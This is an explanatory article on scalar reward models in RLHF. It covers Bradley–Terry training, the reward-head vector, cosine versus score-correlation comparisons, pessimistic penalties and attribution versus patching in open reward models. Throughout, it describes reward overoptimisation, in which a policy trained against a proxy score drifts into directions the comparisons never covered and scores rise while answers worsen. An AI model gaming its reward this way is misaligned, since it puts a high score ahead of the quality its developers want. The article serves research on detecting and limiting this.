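# Goodhart's law in reward models: does the reward-head direction track the quality it is meant to capture?

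## What is a reward model, and what is its reward-head direction?

A reward model is a language model trained on human comparisons of answers to give an answer a numerical score. Developers use the score in place of human judgement when they train another language model or choose among its answers, because people cannot read and rate everything a model writes during training. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT.

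In the common design, a reward model's network turns the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers. The last step multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score. These weights form a vector called the reward-head direction. A model that learns to score highly will give better answers if this direction tracks the quality people meant to reward. If it tracks something that only tends to accompany quality, such as length or a confident tone, scores can rise while the answers fail to improve or get worse, a failure economists call Goodhart's law.

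### From a comparison to a number

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one a rater preferred. To illustrate why people collect these pairs, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Nobody can look up which poem is better, but a reader can still pick one. People also tend to find it easier to choose between two answers than to score either one, and they do it more reliably, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

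Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method that most later work builds on. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, they hired about 40 contractors as labellers. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and pairs from the same ranking closely resemble each other. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step.

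To get from pairs to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assigns each answer a hidden strength p, a positive number, and assumes that a judge prefers A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If each strength is the exponential of a score, p = e^r, the fraction becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

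The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), which is the loss for logistic regression on score differences. It is small when the model gives a high probability to the rater's choice. Suppose a rater preferred A, and the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the probability of the rater's choice is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69 and the loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. If they were equal, the loss would be log 2 ≈ 0.693. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase r_preferred − r_rejected. The strength of the push is proportional to the probability the model gives the rejected answer, which is 0.31 with the original scores and 0.69 with the swapped ones. A pair that is already ranked correctly by a wide margin therefore has almost no further influence.

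The formula doesn't account for how strongly a rater prefers one response, because slight and strong preferences for A produce the same label. Lambert reports that Meta's Llama 2 team tried to keep this information by requiring a larger margin between the two responses' scores when the preference was stronger, but that the Llama 3 team removed the margin term when the gains shrank at larger scale.

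The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. *OR Else* (2026) states that the numerical zero "is not identified". The two answers in a pair also share a prompt, so the constant may differ from one prompt to the next. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and the loss never teaches the model that an answer scoring 3 on a cooking question is better than one scoring 1 on a legal question. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0.

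### The vector that produces the score

An ordinary language model ends in a large matrix, the unembedding, which takes the hidden state h (the model's internal list of numbers at the current position) and produces one number for every item in the vocabulary, often 50,000 or more. The next word comes from those numbers. To make a reward model, developers remove the matrix and put a single vector of weights, w, in its place:

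score = w·h + b

Here b is a constant and h is the hidden state at the last token, where the network has processed the whole prompt and answer. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting the internals of reward models, treats w as the natural axis for every question about how a reward model computes its score. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of the two open reward models Nadaf examines, w has 4,096 entries.

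As a three-entry example, let w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0.1. If answer A has the hidden state (0.5, 0.2, 0.6), its score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.2. If B has (0.3, 0.5, 0.4), its score is 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. These are the same scores as in the earlier pair. The hidden-state difference Δ is (0.2, −0.3, 0.2), so w·Δ = 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. This equals the difference in scores because b cancels, and the model ranks the pair correctly because w·Δ is positive.

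The product w·Δ depends only on the part of Δ that lies along w, so two answers with very different hidden states get the same score if the difference is at right angles to w. For instance, the hidden states may encode the fact that one answer contains a false date, but this affects the score only if that information has a component along w. The direction of w determines which answer scores higher, while its length affects only how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. Doubling w doubles every difference in score but leaves every ranking unchanged.

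In the standard set-up, training adjusts both w and the network beneath the head, so the hidden states also shift to make preferred answers easier to separate from rejected ones. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls the trained hidden state a "preference representation". NVIDIA's reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, is a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a linear predictor on its last hidden layer. The developers trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss for one pass through the data, since longer schedules did no better, and they describe the score as a proxy for the quality of an answer.

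Not every reward model that outputs one number has this form. *OR Else* froze a small Llama model and trained a head with an extra layer of 512 units on top, so no single direction in the Llama model's hidden state determines the score. Other reward models have separate outputs for named qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and so have several directions.

### How developers use the score

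The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N. The policy, the language model being improved, writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. Best-of-N doesn't change the policy's weights. The arbitrary zero point of the reward scale doesn't affect which answer is chosen, because best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt.

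Comparing reward scores across prompts can cause harm in rejection sampling, where developers fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answers. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Taking the best answer to each prompt gives five winners. Taking the five highest scores overall gives two answers to one prompt and none to another. This second method relies on comparisons across prompts, which the reward model was never trained to make.

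Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, over and over. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from ordinary text, so developers subtract a penalty from the score:

score(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the policy's current probability of giving answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely during training loses 0.1 × log 20 ≈ 0.3, so a score of 1.2 becomes 0.9.

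Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation of the reward model, and Lambert reports in the November 2026 edition of the textbook that most RLHF implementations still use it. The penalty depends on how unusual an answer has become, not on whether the answer deserves its score, so it holds back real improvements along with spurious ones.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it for control. For example, the quantity of money in an economy may move in step with spending for years, but once the authorities make it a target, banks and borrowers change their behavior and the relation no longer holds. Critics later used the law to criticize the Thatcher government's money-supply targets. The popular wording,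 "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits and examinations in British universities. The law has several variants, which differ in how the regularity breaks.

A reward model relies on the regularity that, among the answers raters compared, those with higher scores tend to be the ones raters preferred. In the InstructGPT project, most of those answers came from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Training a policy on the score puts pressure on this regularity because it favours whatever raises w·h, including kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the comparisons. The regularity may fail for those answers.

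Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy may earn high scores from the reward model on new prompts too, because it has learned to do what it was trained to do, which is to earn those scores.

### Two gaps between the score and what people want

The score stands at two removes from quality, and the evidence about each is of a different sort.

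What raters choose can differ from what people value. Labellers work under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable labellers may disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeller may also reward confidence in a wrong answer. The labellers are usually not the users, either. In the InstructGPT project, they had to guess from a customer's prompt what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values. They also reported that they put helpfulness to the user first during training, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what they really cared about. A reward model that reproduced the training labels perfectly would therefore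 still have learned different priorities from the ones its developers held.

A reward model's scores can also differ from raters' choices. In the InstructGPT work, training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy. On this measure, a reward model predicts a rater's choices about as well as another rater would, which suggests that much of the remaining error comes from disagreement among people.

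But the same accuracy, such as 72%, can result from different kinds of mistake. When raters disagree because of personal taste, their differences partly cancel out over many raters. A model that overrates long answers, however, makes the same mistake every time, and a policy trained on its score will learn that mistake.

Developers can measure how far a reward model departs from its raters' choices by testing it on comparisons held out from training. This test can't measure how far those choices depart from what people value, because it uses the choices as its standard.

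### Scalar reward models and their rivals in 2026

Scalar reward models, which read a single number off the hidden state, were for some years the usual source of reward for open-ended answers, but developers now also use other methods. For mathematics and code, they often don't need a learned judge, because a program can compare the result with a known solution or run tests on the code. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes these automatically checkable rewards alongside rubrics, which extend the approach to tasks without a single right answer. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion.

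Suppose a rubric has two desirable criteria with weights 3 and 2 and one fault with weight −1. An answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault scores (3 + 0 + 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. This score is more transparent than w·h, but it is still a proxy for quality, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as one.

Generative reward models are language models that write out a judgement before they give a verdict. NVIDIA replaced its scalar model of December 2025 with a generative one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. By October, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA was averaging a generative model's scores over separate rubrics. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models on tasks that are hard to verify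 and has the policy itself act as a generative judge, guided by rubrics.

Others have kept a mixture. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, generative judges and learned outcome reward models, which score finished answers. According to the paper, the outcome models offer a steady signal and efficient training but are more open to reward hacking. Scalar models no longer lead in accuracy on at least some tests. Lambert writes that generative judges tend to trail existing reward models on the usual evaluations, but the rubric-based judge in *Open Rubric System* (2026) averaged 89.4 on four reward-model benchmarks, against 84.3 for the strongest open scalar model. The paper lists the computation needed to run the judge as a main thing to improve. A scalar model needs less because it makes only one pass over the answer and generates no text.

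The analysis of w applies only to scalar reward models, although Goodhart's law applies to any of these rewards that doesn't fully capture what people want. A generative judge writes its score as text, a rubric adds up separate verdicts, and a checker runs a program, so none of them has a single vector w whose direction determines which answer scores higher.

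## What would it mean for the direction to track quality?

Suppose a second vector, v, turned the same hidden states into a perfect score for quality. Then w would track quality to the extent that it is close to v. There are several ways to measure closeness, and one can show almost perfect agreement between two vectors while another shows almost perfect opposition between the same two.

Nobody has v for a real model, and for some sets of preferences no single v exists. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one fixed strength. Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, but A to C only 60% of the time. Under the model, the first two figures imply that A beats C with odds of 81 to 1, or about 99% of the time, so no set of scores fits all three. If most of the training pairs compare A with B or B with C, the gap between the scores of A and C will be much larger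 than if most of them compare A with C directly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves in general that when the Bradley–Terry model can't fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on which answers the developers sampled for comparison. Two teams that sampled different answers could therefore end up with different scores, even with the same raters and unlimited data.

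In practice, researchers use stand-ins for v. One is a direction fitted to fresh human comparisons. Another is a concept direction, the average difference between texts that show a trait and texts that lack it. However, the concept direction depends on which language model wrote the texts.

### Three tests

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs for which w·Δ is positive. It requires raters' labels but not v, so it is the easiest test to run. The result depends on where the answers come from. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on answers from 17 language models. They compared the reward models' rankings with those of a gold reward model using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. One reward model reached 0.705 on new prompts answered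 by the same 17 models, but 0.587 when four other language models answered those prompts.

High accuracy can also come from a flaw in the data that has nothing to do with preference. Testing on held-out pairs guards against memorisation, but not against a flaw that training and test pairs share. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in the published code for LoRe, a method that fits reward directions to individual users. The code stored the preferred answer as plain text but the rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answer reached the model wrapped in square brackets and quotation marks. A direction that picked up the brackets could rank nearly every pair correctly, including the held-out pairs. Held-out accuracy was about 0.98. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way, it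 fell to about 0.59, no better than the pretrained reward model that supplied the hidden states.

The cosine between w and v, w·v / (‖w‖‖v‖), measures the angle between the two vectors and doesn't depend on any data. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, their cosine is typically about ±1/√4096 ≈ ±0.016. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore far larger than chance would produce, even though it looks like a poor match.

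Score correlation is the correlation between the scores that w and v give to the same data. To derive it for preference pairs, put the two answers of each pair in random order, so that Δ averages to zero. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of Δ, which records how much the hidden-state differences vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. The two directions give a pair the score differences w·Δ and v·Δ, and the covariance of these is

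E[(w·Δ)(v·Δ)] = wᵀ E[ΔΔᵀ] v = wᵀΣv

By the same steps, their variances are wᵀΣw and vᵀΣv. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

score correlation = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

The cosine is the same formula without Σ. It equals the score correlation when Δ varies by the same amount in every direction. Otherwise, the score correlation depends mostly on the directions in which answers differ a lot.

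### An example with two axes

Let the hidden states have two axes that vary independently. Δ has a variance of 100 on axis 1 and 0.01 on axis 2, so a typical pair differs by 10 units on axis 1 and by 0.1 on axis 2. Let w = (0.1, 1) and v = (0.1, −1). The two vectors give axis 1 the same weight and axis 2 opposite weights. Both have a squared length of 1.01, and both give score differences with a variance of 0.01 × 100 + 1 × 0.01 = 1.01. So

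cosine = (0.01 − 1) / 1.01 ≈ −0.98

score correlation = (0.01 × 100 − 1 × 0.01) / 1.01 ≈ +0.98

The vectors w and v point in nearly opposite directions, but they produce nearly identical scores on this data because axis 1 contributes about 1 point to a typical score difference and axis 2 contributes only about 0.1.

If Δ is Gaussian, two directions with score correlation ρ rank a share 1 − arccos(ρ)/π of the pairs the same way, which is about 94% here. In the other 6%, the answers are nearly equal on axis 1. The two directions would barely differ in ranking accuracy. If raters chose between answers with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that v implies, v would rank about 67.6% of their choices correctly and w about 67.2%. It would take roughly 16,000 held-out pairs to distinguish that gap from sampling noise.

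Moving an answer one unit along axis 2 adds a point under w and subtracts a point under v. One unit is ten standard deviations on that axis, so the comparisons would almost never include two answers that far apart. But w gives ten times as much reward for a unit along axis 2 as for a unit along axis 1. If a policy can write answers that are further along axis 2, training on w will favour them, and each one will be worse under v.

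The cosine depends on the units of the axes, so this doesn't make it the better test. If we divide axis 1 by 10 and multiply axis 2 by 10, each has a variance of 1. To keep every score the same, the weights must become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the cosine is now +0.98. The score correlation hasn't changed. It describes answers like those in the data, which is what someone filtering ordinary answers needs to know. But someone training a policy hard against w needs to know what happens along axis 2, and they can't learn that from a correlation computed on ordinary pairs.

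### What the comparisons leave open

The example has a counterpart in statistical theory. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied the case where the true reward is linear in fixed features, raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the developer fits a direction ŵ by the usual loss. If w* is the true direction, d the number of dimensions and n the number of comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ

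√( (ŵ − w*)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w*) ) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

where C doesn't depend on n. The left-hand side isn't the ordinary distance between the two directions. It is the typical error in score differences on the pairs in the training data. In the two-axis example, w − v = (0, 2), which has an ordinary length of 2, but the left-hand side is only √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. A bound of 0.2 limits the error in the weight on axis 1 to 0.02 while allowing an error of 2 on axis 2.

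More comparisons help, but slowly. By the usual large-sample approximation, it takes about 30 comparisons for the weight on axis 1 to be two standard errors from zero. Axis 2 takes about 2,000, even though its weight is ten times as large. A real hidden state has thousands of axes, and the variance along some of them may be so small that no practical number of comparisons would determine their weights.

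This matters if quality sometimes depends on such axes, and Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) give reasons to think it does in *When Distance Distracts*. They calculated how strongly each pair changes w during training. The gradient on w is the probability the model gives to the rejected answer, multiplied by Δ, so its size depends on the length of Δ as well as on how wrong the model is. A pair with nearly identical hidden states therefore hardly changes w, even when the model ranks it wrongly.

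In RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs sorted by type, the reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states. In one such pair, the answers are nearly identical pieces of code, but a logical error makes one useless. In the safety pairs, one answer often refuses a harmful request while the other complies, and their hidden states are far apart. Xie and colleagues divided each pair's loss by the length of its Δ, relative to a running average, so that close pairs count for more. Across two small models, of 2 and 3 billion parameters, and two datasets, accuracy rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points on reasoning pairs and by 1.2 to 1.7 points on average. So the hidden states held usable information about correctness that ordinary training had underused, at least in small models. The gain was smaller on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark built around subtle differences. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 54.0%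 to 55.8%, and accuracy on code stayed at 50%, the same as guessing.

Zhu and colleagues assume fixed features, but training a standard reward model changes the hidden states as well as w. For each pair, the loss pushes the preferred answer's hidden state along w and the rejected answer's the opposite way. Hong and colleagues tracked the effect in four models of between 1 and 3 billion parameters. The developers initialized w randomly with a length of about 1, and its length was still about 1 after training. The differences between the paired hidden states kept growing, and their lengths became more spread out. The unchanged length of w doesn't prove that its direction stayed the same, but it is consistent with w staying near its random starting point while the rest of the network does most of the learning and arranges the hidden states around it.

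The gradient from each pair changes w only along that pair's Δ. Under plain gradient descent, any part of w at right angles to all the training differences therefore keeps its initial random value. That part doesn't change the score difference within any training pair, but it does affect the score of any later answer that moves in its direction.

How many directions do the training data fill? Hong and colleagues measured this with the effective rank. Take the singular values of the matrix of hidden states, which give the spread of the data along its main axes, divide them by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and compute exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). If ten axes have equal spread and the rest none, the result is 10. For the two-axis example it is about 1.06. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, the effective rank was 23.3 on its training data and 33.8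 on RM-Bench. Answers from outside the training set thus spread into directions that the training answers had left almost empty. (The measure uses the hidden states of single answers, not the differences within pairs, so it is only an indirect guide to Σ.)

Hong and colleagues' own model makes it less likely that RM-Bench is simply a more varied dataset. They trained the model on the same preference data but added a penalty on the square of the average reward in each batch, which discourages extreme scores. Its effective rank was about 33.5 on both datasets. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the model without the penalty was Skywork's own release. At the penalty's strongest setting, accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy didn't change. When Xie and colleagues applied the same penalty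 to their 2-billion-parameter model, its average score on RewardBench didn't change either.

### A direct test on two sets of human preferences

Eldagla and colleagues come closest to comparing w with v directly. They froze the hidden states of the same Skywork model and fitted new directions to two datasets that record who made each choice. PRISM has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, mostly on value-laden prompts, and Community Alignment has 15,000 participants in five countries. After filtering, the comparison used 1,029 people from PRISM and 200 from Community Alignment.

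Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, gives user u the reward direction V(w̄ + δᵤ). The columns of V are eight candidate directions, w̄ is a set of weights that all users share, and δᵤ holds the user's deviations from those weights. The fit uses the Bradley–Terry loss with penalties on the squared lengths of Vw̄ and Vδᵤ. Setting every δᵤ to zero leaves one shared direction, Vw̄. It can stand in for v because it is the direction that best predicts what these people preferred, given these hidden states and penalties. The table compares Vw̄ with the model's pretrained head.

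| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, refitted direction and pretrained head | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| Score correlation, refitted direction and pretrained head | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Ranking accuracy, pretrained head | 0.590 | 0.636 |
| Ranking accuracy, refitted direction | 0.633 | 0.705 |
| Ranking accuracy, refitted direction without its component along the head | 0.629 | 0.663 |
| Score correlation, that remainder and pretrained head | 0.55 | 0.08 |

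On PRISM, the cosine between the refitted direction and the head is no larger than that of two random vectors. But for Gaussian data, a score correlation of 0.63 would mean that the two rank about 72% of pairs the same way, and a correlation of 0.75 would mean 77%.

The last row shows how unevenly the data vary. On Community Alignment, the component along the head makes up about 0.3% of the refitted direction's squared length, yet removing it cut the score correlation from 0.75 to 0.08. The formula implies that score differences vary about 19 times as widely along the head as along the remainder, and about 10 times as widely on PRISM. A real reward model therefore has the same kind of imbalance as the two-axis example, though smaller than that example's ratio of 100.

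We would expect this imbalance if training pushes preferred and rejected answers apart along w. A second result also suggests this. The average of the preferred hidden states minus the rejected ones had a cosine of 0.43 with the head on PRISM and 0.45 on Community Alignment, and it ranked held-out pairs about as well as the head did.

Refitted directions can also have a low cosine with each other and still give nearly the same scores, so a low cosine proves little by itself. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92, and the direction from one half ranked the other half's pairs almost as accurately as that half's own direction did (0.670 against 0.672).

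The refitted direction's better accuracy shows that the hidden states contained information about these people's preferences that the pretrained head ignored or weighted badly. However, Skywork trained its head on other comparisons, so the gap may reflect a different population and different prompts as much as a fault in the head. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the accuracies in the table come from a single split of the data. In a separate experiment on Community Alignment with five random seeds, the method beat the head by 0.030 on average, less than half the gap of 0.069 in the table. A standard logistic regression on the same hidden states did worse than the head on PRISM, at 0.576, and only slightly better on Community Alignment, at 0.649, so the gain seems to depend on how one regularises the fit.

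The refitted directions didn't transfer well either. The direction fitted to PRISM ranked 59.8% of Community Alignment pairs correctly, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained head. Its scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the scores from the direction fitted to Community Alignment, although the cosine between the two directions was only 0.033. Each refitted direction tracked its own raters' preferences better than the pretrained head did, but there is no sign that the PRISM direction tracked quality in general any better.

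Eldagla and colleagues found no evidence in their setting that a single direction does poorly because people want different things. Dropping each person's deviation from the shared direction changed accuracy on Community Alignment by −0.0007, with a standard deviation of 0.0019. For people whom the model hadn't seen, fitting a personal deviation to between 5 and 50 of their choices never beat the shared direction. The method can detect personal preferences if they are strong enough. When the researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, held-out accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83. But all of these results come from one reward model, and the method could have missed weaker preferences or ones that the model's hidden states don't represent linearly.

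### Caution where the data are thin

If the comparisons leave some of w undetermined, a developer can at least avoid relying on that part. Zhu and colleagues analysed a way to do this, which statisticians call pessimism. Instead of taking the fitted direction at face value, they consider every direction that is compatible with the data and judge a policy by the one that gives it the lowest value. For linear rewards this comes down to subtracting a penalty:

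cautious value = ŵ·x − f · √( xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x )

Here x is the average feature vector of the policy's answers minus a reference vector, f is the bound on the error in ŵ, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse finite. The penalty is large when x points in a direction along which the training pairs hardly varied.

In the two-axis example, f = 0.2 is just large enough for v to count as compatible with the data. With this f, and ignoring λ, a unit of movement along axis 1 adds 0.1 to the reward and incurs a penalty of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so it is still worth making. A unit along axis 2 adds 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so its cautious value is −1, the same as its value under v.

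The penalty uses a reference vector because comparisons give no information about what all the answers have in common. Suppose the only two answers have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the comparison data never vary on the first axis. Without a reference vector, the penalty would be very large for both answers. Subtracting (1, 0) from each answer's features removes the shared part.

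Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible answers and proved that a policy that trusts the ordinary fit loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons it has. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This guarantee requires the data to cover the features of the best policy's answers. If the best answers lie along axis 2, the pessimistic policy will avoid them too.

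They also suggest that the KL divergence penalty in ordinary RLHF is a rough form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy near answers like those in the data. But the penalty doesn't distinguish changes along axis 1, where the score is reliable, from changes along axis 2, where it isn't.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested the idea on language models in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). They computed a similar uncertainty, b√(hᵀM⁻¹h), where h is the hidden state of an answer, M summarises the hidden states of all the answers in the preference data, and b is a constant. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, with a 13-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, and sampled answers every ten steps. As the proxy reward diverged from the gold reward,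 the uncertainty of the policy's answers generally rose, which is evidence that optimisation carries a policy into poorly covered directions. The uncertainty also tracked the gap between the two rewards more closely than disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did, especially on a summarisation task.

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against the worst reward head within a confidence region, with reward measured relative to a set of reference answers. As judged by GPT-4 and humans, the resulting policy beat one from ordinary training in 31% of dialogue comparisons and lost in 20%, with the rest tied. On summaries it won 75% and lost 18%. Part of that advantage on summaries came from the reference answers, since the policy won 55% and lost 39% against ordinary training that also used them. The formula for the uncertainty relies on a theorem about infinitely wide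 networks, so the experiments support it better than the proof does.

Another response is to update the head as the policy changes. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the policy's own hidden states into the reward model and update its scoring head at every training step. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, rose by 5.2 to 8.0 points. But the method uses no new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If w has the wrong sign on axis 2, these labels will tend to reinforce the error.

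New human comparisons could correct the sign if they cover the right direction. Zhu and colleagues point out that their analysis can also be used to choose which pairs to show raters, namely those with the largest √(Δᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ). In the two-axis example, these are pairs that differ along axis 2. If someone could write pairs that differ by one unit on axis 2 and not at all on axis 1, about 20 of them would be as informative about the weight on axis 2 as 2,000 ordinary comparisons.

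## Can the direction be read, and does reading it explain the score?

Anyone who downloads an open reward model can inspect w. Its individual entries mean little to a person, so researchers compare w with things they can name, such as a layer of the network or a trait like confidence. Most of these comparisons are quick to compute, but it is much harder to tell whether they explain why one answer outscores another.

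Researchers can even extract the wrong vector. The published code for LoRe, the method whose high accuracy came from stray brackets, had another error, which Eldagla and colleagues corrected. It loaded the reward model without its trained head and took the last linear layer it found, so the "reward direction" was one column of a matrix inside the network.

### Splitting the score into parts

A transformer builds its hidden state by addition. At the last token it starts from a vector that stands for the token itself, and each layer then adds two more vectors. One comes from the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other comes from a small network called an MLP, which processes each position separately. In a 32-layer model the final hidden state is a sum of 65 vectors: the starting vector e, the attention outputs a₁ to a₃₂ and the MLP outputs m₁ to m₃₂.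 Since the head is linear, the score is a sum as well:

score = w·e + (w·a₁ + w·m₁) + … + (w·a₃₂ + w·m₃₂) + b

Splitting the score this way is called component attribution. It is exact except for a normalisation step that rescales the sum just before the head. Nadaf treats this step as part of w.

Stopping the sum after a given layer gives a running score. In April 2026, Nadaf subtracted the rejected answer's running score from the preferred answer's for each preference pair and noted the layer at which the gap first reached half its final size. Nadaf tested Skywork's model and ArmoRM, an open reward model with 19 named outputs. Each model scored about 695 pairs from RewardBench: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

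In Skywork's model, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, with little difference between categories. In ArmoRM, the category averages ranged from 64% to 78%, and individual pairs varied much more. In both models and all three categories for which Nadaf reports attribution, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs, compared with about 31 for a component picked at random.

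These models may work out which answer is better before their last few layers. The running score only registers a preference once it lies along w, and earlier layers may hold the same information in other directions. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model called SARM that discards the upper half of a Llama network and computes the score from the middle. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, against 71.8 for Skywork's model. This shows that half the depth can be enough, but it isn't direct evidence about the middle layers of Skywork's model, because they retrained SARM's remaining layers on preference pairs.

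### Attribution against patching

Attribution divides the score among the model's components but doesn't test whether each one matters causally. Researchers test this with activation patching. They run the model on the preferred answer but replace one component's output with its output from the rejected answer. The rest of the network then recomputes, and the change in the score is the component's effect. If attribution were a good guide to causes, the components with the largest contributions would also have the largest patching effects.

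Nadaf ranked 64 components both ways, using one pair from each of three categories. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pair | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness pair | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety pair | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

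For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed the most, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but patching them had almost no effect on the score. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points.

Attribution and patching can differ for good reasons. An early component might detect a false date and write this on an axis at right angles to w, and a late component might read that axis and subtract 2 points along w. Attribution then gives the early component 0 and the late one −2, although the penalty depends on both, and patching either one would change the score. If a backup component subtracts the 2 points whenever the late one fails to, patching the late component has no effect on the score, but its attribution is still −2.

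Nadaf attributes the results to this kind of redundancy, in which other paths make up for a missing late MLP. But redundancy can't fully explain the result for the last MLP, because only the normalisation and the head come after it. If its 5.60 points are its share of the gap between the two answers, replacing its output at the last token should shrink the gap by roughly that much.

The way the library aligns the two answers may explain the discrepancy better. The answers usually differ in length, so the library copies activations only for the positions that both texts have, counting from the start. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token keeps its own activations. The head uses only that token, so patching the last MLP has no effect. Patching an early layer still has an effect, because later attention blocks carry the change forward to the last token. For pairs like this, the method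 would produce the pattern that Nadaf found even in a network with no redundancy.

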